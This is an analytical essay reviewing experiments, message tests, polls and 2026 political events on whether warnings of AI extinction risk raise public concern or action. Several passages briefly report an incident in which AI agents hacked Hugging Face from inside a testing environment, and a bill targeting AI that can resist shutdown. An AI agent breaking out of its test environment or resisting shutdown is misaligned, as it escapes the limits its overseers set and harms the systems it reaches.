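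A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory also pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other property of the articles could have caused the differences. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistics. The safest conclusion is that a frightening article can raise people's estimates of the risk without winning more support for regulation than a hopeful one.

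Vividness may help too, but the measured benefit is tiny. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a biased facial-recognition system. Half the stories were about one identifiable victim and the others gave statistics. Every story increased concern, and those with a victim increased it by 0.06 scale points more than the statistical ones, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

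Readers also rated the victims' stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. Ward and colleagues conclude that communicators should make the risks vivid, but most of their stories were not about catastrophe. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, a future danger from misuse, not loss of control. They acknowledge that extinction has no identifiable victim yet. They suggest describing billions of AI systems that earn money and rent computers, because that is easier to imagine than an AI asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell. They did not test either image.

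Critics of phrases such as "AI thinks" worry that human-sounding language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on Americans from Prolific in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests what to watch or buy) into two versions. In one version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Among 718 people, the wording made little or no difference to views on matters such as loss of control, job replacement and AI's effect on society.

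Communicators probably don't need to worry much about an occasional "thinks" or "decides". But people read the articles only once, and Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure might still have an effect. The articles were also neutral explainers, not arguments about danger, and the researchers did not test whether saying that an AI "wants" to stay switched on leads people to imagine that it is afraid.

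Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, to check that a text could change people's answers in one sitting. Afterwards these readers had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37 for confidence in safety testing.

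The result on loss of control, the belief most central to the argument, was inconclusive. The packet may have had no effect on this belief, or the group may have been too small to reveal one. The questions about loss of control and safety testing also differed before and after reading, which adds noise and could by itself produce an apparent change. The question about society was the same both times, so that shift is more convincing. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

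### Trusted sources and real incidents

When the Observatory tested news items in April 2023, 52 percent of participants moved AI up their list of extinction causes after reading an article from The Economist, compared with about 30 percent for two items from Fox News. More than 80 percent had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more effective.

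This is plausible but far from established. With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and it compares the best and worst of seven items. The Fox News video raised participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction by roughly 8 points, about as much as The Economist did. The largest rise, 11 points, followed an article by Yudkowsky in Time, while another Time article raised the average by only about 4. Content may have mattered more than the outlet. Longer articles also tended to have more effect, but nobody tested long and short versions of the same article.

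Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that an actual incident can persuade people who are not persuaded by executives' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In July the message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the message was an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the hack, many were horrified, and what had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

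The first result fits the widespread distrust of AI company heads. The improvement in August is harder to attribute to the incident, because Engagious also made other changes. For example, the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures and had no control group. People who have just heard about the incident may also overlook how much of the argument is still speculative.

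### The results side by side

| Study | Participants | What they read, saw or heard | Compared with | Result | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3,627 blog readers | One of four essays | An unrelated essay | Concern rose 0.5 points (scale 1–10), no significant difference between the four | About two-thirds of the effect left after a month |
| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch | News articles and videos | Earlier answers | Estimated chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | None |
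| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 Americans | Seven news items | Earlier answers | Concern rose 0.7–1.5 points (scale 0–10) | None |
| Ward and colleagues | 1,794 people in three countries | Stories about AI harms | Victim against statistics | Concern 0.06 points higher with a victim | None |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Fearful, hopeful or mixed article | Control group | "Extremely high" risk: 9% after the fearful article, 2% in the control group | None |
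| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four short texts | The other texts | 79% said they were more concerned, no significant difference between texts | None |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Talk and discussion | Earlier answers | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | None |
| Hou and colleagues, wording | 718 Americans | Neutral articles | Human-sounding against plain wording | Little or no difference | None |
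| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" | 97 Americans | Texts on catastrophic risks and harms | Earlier answers | More negative about AI's effect on society, inconclusive on loss of control | None |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Scripts with and without the hacking incident | The earlier round | Catastrophe seemed more plausible, no figures | None |

The results in the table are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. The most consistent finding is that average concern rose wherever researchers measured it before and after a warning. A shared weakness of the studies is that many participants knew they were reading something meant to alarm them. Many also came from Prolific, whose users are more liberal and better educated than average, as a commenter on Georgiadis's summary warns.

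The results differ most clearly on newcomers, who at Harvard changed their minds far more than people who knew the subject well. In Alexander's trial, about 1,000 participants with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, which he did not consider much of a difference. Newcomers shifted more in both studies, and Alexander's sample was much larger, so they are probably somewhat easier to persuade, but by less than the Harvard figures suggest.

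### What the tests leave out

None of these researchers asked people to explain, in their own words, why AI might escape human control. Hou and colleagues gave readers a comprehension test, but used it to exclude anyone who had not read carefully.

Alexander came closest to measuring which parts of the argument people accept, by asking about several steps separately. On his ten-point scale, the average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for how likely it was to then defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The rating for human-level AI arriving before 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9. His readers therefore doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2100 more than they doubted that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. But the word "hostile" may have made some of them think of film robots.

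These studies also mostly treat a rise in concern as success. A good explanation should sometimes lower a person's estimate of the risk, for instance if they thought today's chatbots were about to kill everyone. To tell better understanding from alarm, researchers could check whether readers still distinguish a chatbot from a superintelligence, and whether they can state a serious objection as well as the argument. They could also give some participants a sceptic's reply afterwards, since people outside an experiment are likely to hear one. Engagious tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Its makers did not report whether it weakened the warning.

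There is even less evidence about what people do later. Johanna found that readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk about the risk in the next six months, but she did not check whether they did. Engagious found that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so raising concern may not be necessary to win support for a policy.

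Changing what people do may be harder than changing what they say. In the same megastudy of climate messages, several messages changed attitudes, but none increased donations to environmental causes. In a trial on AI in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and more than a quarter of them signed a petition for regulation, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). That total includes people who read about harms other than extinction, so it does not show that the argument for existential risk persuaded anyone to sign. To find that out, researchers have to compare the effects of reading about each harm, as Trippenbach and colleagues also tried to do with a message test.

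## Does fear of extinction lead people to act, or do nearer harms move them more?

Campaigners for AI laws need voters to care about AI as well as agree with them. Suppose 70 percent of voters want safety tests for powerful AI, but they choose their representative for her record on prices and immigration. She can oppose the tests without losing her seat, and the companies that would pay for them will remember how she voted. Campaigners therefore try to raise AI's salience, meaning its rank among voters' priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions shape the outcome more than public opinion does. In November 2025 they expected this to favour the AI industry, which had a strong lobby and a sympathetic White House. They ran their message test to learn which harms could make people care enough to act.

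### Eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, produced the paper with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues openly want a public movement for regulation. They also write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see such warnings fail. But the result supported a strategy they had already defended on psychological grounds.

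In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when the question named a harm, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues add that about 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Similar shares of people therefore said they worried about loss of control and about jobs, so such questions can't show which harm a campaign should put first.

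The message test was meant to show which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and people picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. A message scores above zero if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

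The set contained three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactic. Some stated a risk, while others told a story or appealed to what most people think.

Jobs was the best-performing theme on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

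One badly received message could change a theme's position. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero, but the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that it lowered the average. Three different messages about extinction might have done better or worse than the three tested.

### From a low score to a campaign strategy

People in the test only said which messages they found compelling, and nobody signed a petition or wrote to anyone. The megastudy of climate messages shows that such answers can differ greatly from what people do.

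The scores are also relative. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had alarmed people enough to sign a petition, and the ranking could have been the same if none had. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk messaging is "ineffective" with the general public, but their test can show only that people found it less compelling than the alternatives. Outside the test, a campaign message rarely appears beside three rival messages about AI.

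Tests that compare average responses can miss the few people who would do the most for a campaign. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 200 people in every thousand to sign a petition, while one about extinction persuades 50, five of whom then volunteer every week for years. The jobs message would rank higher in the test and would be the better choice for a group that needs signatures, but a group that needs organisers might do better with the extinction message.

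Even the best-scoring theme may produce little political action. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for a campaign about jobs, because retraining puts no pressure on legislators.

The best message may also depend on the audience. In its five-country survey, Seismic asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements, then statistically sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. It was looking for groups that were both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, represents about 20 million people across the five countries. They use AI eagerly, protest more than most people, and are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost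 everything in their job. A message about jobs suits them well. The World Guardians, about 31 million people, feel more secure in their jobs but worry about the wider world, future generations and AI making decisions in war. They also vote and sign petitions, so they may be more open to a message about catastrophe than the average American in the test.

The test does support the narrower advice that someone with one sentence to persuade a random American to sign a petition in October 2025 should probably have started with jobs or children. Unprompted awareness rose in 2026, even before Coxon's warning, so that advice may be out of date and the same test might now produce a different ranking.

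### Would laws on nearer harms reduce the risk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want policy to address extinction too, and they hope that public anger about nearer harms will lead to laws that also help with the larger risk. Their main example is suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators who want to prevent more of them might require safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules on who is liable for harm. Officials could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, which grew when separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as one cause. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not as a prediction.

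They also say the plan could fail if legislators stopped at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public but do nothing about a company training a far more capable system. Some broader measures would help more than others against extinction. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Courts mostly award damages after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Tests before release are more promising, because they would give officials experience and the power to delay a product. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from inside a testing environment, so a law that applies only at release would come too late for some dangers.

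The other difficulty is that starting with nearer harms may take too long. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, told the same panel that he understood the idea of "starting with kids" but wanted comprehensive federal oversight at once, because events would move quickly. A movement can begin with chatbots and work its way up if general AI is decades away, but if it is only a few years away, any laws after the first ones may come too late.

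Fear of extinction has already led to proposals that address extinction directly. In early September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban AI systems that surpass human cognition and can resist being shut down. The bill would also halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Yudkowsky and Soares's book led Casar to worry about extinction, according to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. TIME reported that the campaign group ControlAI wrote a similar British bill and was consulted on the American one. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (sayerji, 2026) quotes the TIME article while attacking the campaign, and corrects an earlier claim that ControlAI had drafted both bills.

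Coxon's warning drew a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from AI company staff, including from legislators who do not often join debates about AI, according to Sowetan's *US legislators call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* (2026). Soares, who had once struggled to get legislators' attention, arranged to meet one representative in Washington that month, and about six members came through the room asking questions such as how much time was left.

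These events weaken the claim that talk of extinction cannot move politics, but announcing a bill is much easier than passing one. President Trump rejected a ban. Ted Cruz was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Coxon did not prompt that bill, since Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for quite a while.

### What people say they want

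Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly. How many want them to stop depends on what else a pollster offers.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In a poll for Politico, Public First asked adults to choose between pausing and continuing AI development, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development.

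| Poll (September 2026) | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

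The results are fairly consistent. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Politico poll did not offer a slowdown as an option, so some people who preferred one probably chose a pause, while others chose to continue or said they did not know. The 48 percent figure therefore probably includes people who would settle for less than a pause.

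The 68 percent support for the Sanders–Casar bill is harder to compare, because respondents were judging a package that included a ban on superintelligence and a promise that the pause would end. Data for Progress published the figure the day after Coxon resigned, so his thread is unlikely to explain it.

Support crosses party lines more than the politicians' statements suggest. Sixty-three percent of Republicans backed the bill from Sanders and Casar, two of the most left-wing members of Congress. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of people who voted on the right in 2024 wanted a pause, as did 58 percent of those who voted on the left. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's view that such figures point to a "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics.

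None of the three questions asked people for their reasons. A person can want AI to slow down because she fears extinction, or because her employer has bought software that does half her job. Supporting a pause in a poll also requires no sacrifice. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's salience rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

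### What people did in 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys and campaign groups' donation and membership figures would track salience better than internet searches do. Donation and membership figures also show what people do, as would counts of letters to legislators. Without such counts, the best evidence of what Americans did comes from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

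The election polls seem to contradict each other about whether AI mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

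The two figures can both be right, because AI probably influenced many votes without being the deciding issue in most of them. Voters can call many things a major factor, whereas the Cygnal figure reflects what most drove their vote. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The 56 percent for data centres is modest by comparison. When voters had to pick their single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

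Voters acted much more clearly when data centres were on the ballot. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Republican and Democratic areas voted much the same way, according to Persily.

Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a team of survey researchers, describes their August poll of 1,000 American adults. Sixty-five percent opposed data centres in their community. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, which could include a fear of extinction.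 The poll came before Coxon's warning, so this group may have grown by November.

This is good evidence that nearer harms move people, but the harm in this case was not one of the six themes in the message test. People can see a data centre from the road, and a ballot measure let them vote to stop it, but they had no vote on superintelligence. The truck driver Ron Theusch said there was nothing he could do to control AI, while voters in these 41 places could do something about at least one part of it. The difference in behaviour may therefore be due as much to having a way to act as to the harm itself.

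The result also illustrates the worry about narrow laws. A town that keeps out a data centre protects its own water supply, but the company can build in another town and train the same system there. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development, though few of the voters said that was their aim.

Candidates often combined extinction with other grievances. After winning his Senate race in Georgia, Jon Ossoff said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI risks human extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The line is as much about the selfishness of the rich as about AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar, despite his own worry about extinction, said the new Democratic House majority had to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom,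 and lives from AI billionaires". Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard little anger about any one thing AI was doing. Voters told him that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control. A year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had written that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives.

Political donations on AI were large but came mostly from a few rich people and companies. Public First, a funding group that shares its name with the British polling firm, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Its backers include Anthropic and Amodei. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is partly funded by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those candidates were in safe seats, so the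 group's higher success rate is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

The clearest signs that fear of AI itself leads people to act come from inside the industry. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the group after his employees protested strongly. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Giving up a job is a much bigger sacrifice than answering a poll. But these employees understand AI much better than most of the public, and they had an obvious way to act.

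### Two films about catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues name *The Day After* (1983) and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) among the films that mobilised the public. The second, Al Gore's documentary about climate change, is an awkward example for their case because the problem seemed as distant and abstract to most viewers in 2006 as AI takeover does now.

Nolan (2010), in *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, found that watching the documentary had the three effects in the title, but that willingness to act did not necessarily lead to action. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, found that purchases of carbon offsets, which let people pay to cancel out some of their emissions, rose in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film. The increase was about 50 percent relative to other areas in the two months after the film's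 release. There was little sign that people who bought offsets because of the film did so again a year later. A warning about a distant danger can therefore change behaviour when viewers have something easy to do, but the change may not last.

Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film showing a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on a single evening. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams et al., 1986) compared opinion polls taken just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in views. Many viewers already feared nuclear war, and there was already a large movement against nuclear weapons, so the film may have had few people left to persuade.

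The Day After may have mattered more through its effect on one viewer, Ronald Reagan. He watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. He had many other reasons to sign, including a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal, so nobody can tell how much the film contributed. Casar's response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a similar but smaller case. A message that does badly with the average person can still affect policy if it persuades someone with the power to write a bill.

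## What harm can publicising the risk do?

Casar worried about extinction after reading a book and then proposed a bill. Other people could respond to the same warning by giving up hope, or by investing in the companies that build AI. Critics have raised several objections of this kind. Researchers have tested the objection about distraction in large experiments, but the evidence for most of the others is a handful of cases.

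### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* cites it as an example of the criticism that existential risk gets too much attention. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the case more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, and they consider extinction through a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. They compare it to an asteroid strike, a risk that governments spend little on because other problems are more pressing.

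Their main point is that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also copy one another's priorities, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same problem. Time spent on extinction can't be spent on addressing surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, which already hurt people.

Richards and colleagues add that laws written for a future superintelligence can get in the way of other laws. For example, a law that bans companies from publishing their models for anyone to download might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. This objection would hold even if attention were unlimited.

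Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that their tone was the same.

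Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
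| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

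Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study did not reproduce this result, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had everyone rate all the statements instead of one chosen at random. Judging by its reported figures, reading about extinction is unlikely to lower the rating by more than about 0.2 points. In the first study, the warning even made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

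The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. But participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are worried about months of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate both as serious, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one subject has to choose between them.

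The ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 is somewhat reassuring about the first of these problems. After weeks of headlines about extinction, Americans were still much more likely to see a high risk of lost jobs than of extinction, and 54 percent saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, according to The Pulse of NH.

This evidence does not show what legislators and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

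*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks at what governments did after the warnings of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. The British government did emphasise existential risk at its Bletchley Park summit, but the paper treats this as an exception because international meetings naturally discuss global dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

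Funders do not seem to have stopped supporting work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so the second grant may reflect priorities from before the statement.

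These examples show that governments and funders did not neglect present harms. They can't show whether either would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also all predate 2026, when Congress began to take extinction far more seriously. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

Part of the dispute assumes that concern about AI's present harms competes with concern about existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where AI-written falsehoods are widespread might respond badly to a severe pandemic. Where this is true, work on the present harm also reduces the larger risk. The argument doesn't help much with the choice between cleaning biased training data and studying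 how to make a superintelligence accept correction, since these are separate jobs done by different people.

### Free advertising

Another objection is that warnings of catastrophe make AI sound powerful and therefore worth buying. The Nature editorial argued that such warnings encourage investment and a race between nations. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, as the warnings multiplied. But ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed researchers at about the same time, which explains both increases without one causing the other.

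If the warnings are advertising for AI, they haven't given ordinary Americans a high opinion of it. In the October poll, 20 percent saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 38 percent saw little or no chance. Investors may have reacted differently, since a technology that could replace most workers appeals to shareholders even though it frightens employees.

It is hard to tell from the companies' own behaviour whether they regard public fear of AI as good publicity. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that regarded fear as good publicity would have less reason to do this, though it might still welcome vague warnings from its chief executive and not want its engineers to give specific ones.

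There is better evidence that the argument has drawn people into building AI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his account is plausible. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he feared what Google might do with general AI, and employees worried about safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. People who believe that somebody will build a dangerous technology have a reason to want to build it first, and more carefully.

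These cases involve a small number of wealthy or highly skilled people, most of whom heard the argument long before it was widely reported. Few people who watch a film about *AI 2027* could start a rival to OpenAI. Explaining the risk quietly to experts and donors therefore did not avoid this harm, and may have caused more of it than mass publicity does.

### Turning the risk into a party issue

If one party adopts the warning, supporters of the other may reject it without considering the argument. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed a threat to humanity, according to The Messenger's *Poll: Majority of Americans Believe AI is a Risk to Humans*. People who had voted for Trump in 2020 were more worried than Biden voters, by 70 to 60 percent. By October 2026 the order had reversed, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high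 risk of extinction.

Yet several accounts of Politico's poll a month earlier describe the two sides as close. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports "little difference between Republicans and Democrats". That is true of the most extreme answer, but adding the next category reveals a gap. The table uses the breakdown in The Blaze, the October poll, and an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times.

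| What people said | Poll | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a significant risk of it | Politico | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk of it | Politico | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk of greater inequality | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% | 30 |
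| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The fairest comparison is between the 9-point gap for "at least significant" and the 16-point gap for "high risk". Part of the remaining difference comes from who counts as a Republican. Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote, while ABC and its partners asked which party they belonged to and counted independents separately. An independent who voted for Trump is therefore grouped with the right only in Politico's poll. Independents gave answers in between (34 percent saw a high risk), so including them among each side's voters would bring the two sides closer.

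Chance could explain much of the rest. The two gaps differ by 7 points, give or take about 7 if each side made up about a third of each sample. Some Republicans may also have changed their minds in the month between the polls, as Trump dismissed the danger.

The reversal since 2023 is harder to attribute to question wording, but nobody has shown that publicity caused it. Biden was president during the earlier poll and Trump during the later ones, and people may worry less about a technology when they trust the government in charge of it. Among Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement, 80 percent approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans.

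So far, partisan division over AI is mild by American standards. The political scientist Matt Levendusky calls the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control. In September, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right, headlined the same event on the dangers of AI, Common Dreams reports. One sign of change is that Americans trusted the two parties about equally on AI in April 2026, but by October they preferred the Democrats by 26 to 19 percent. About half trusted neither, so either party could still win the public's trust on the issue.

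### Distress, fatalism and violence

Evidence that warnings of extinction damage people's mental health is mostly anecdotal. Parents have described being frightened by what they read, and a commenter on Alexander's trial suspected that some participants dropped out because the subject upset them. These accounts don't show how many people become seriously distressed, or for how long. The message tests could have included a follow-up survey about sleep or anxiety a few weeks later, at little extra cost.

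Fatalism is a little easier to study. In the poll of registered voters that Jain describes, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. So about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting extinction therefore had almost no connection with treating AI as a priority.

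Some of these voters may feel powerless. Others may have ticked "likely" without much conviction, or may expect extinction so far in the future that immediate concerns such as rent come first. The pollsters did not ask them why. Readers of Johanna's frightening article were slightly keener than the control group to learn more, which is a small reason to doubt that fear paralyses people.

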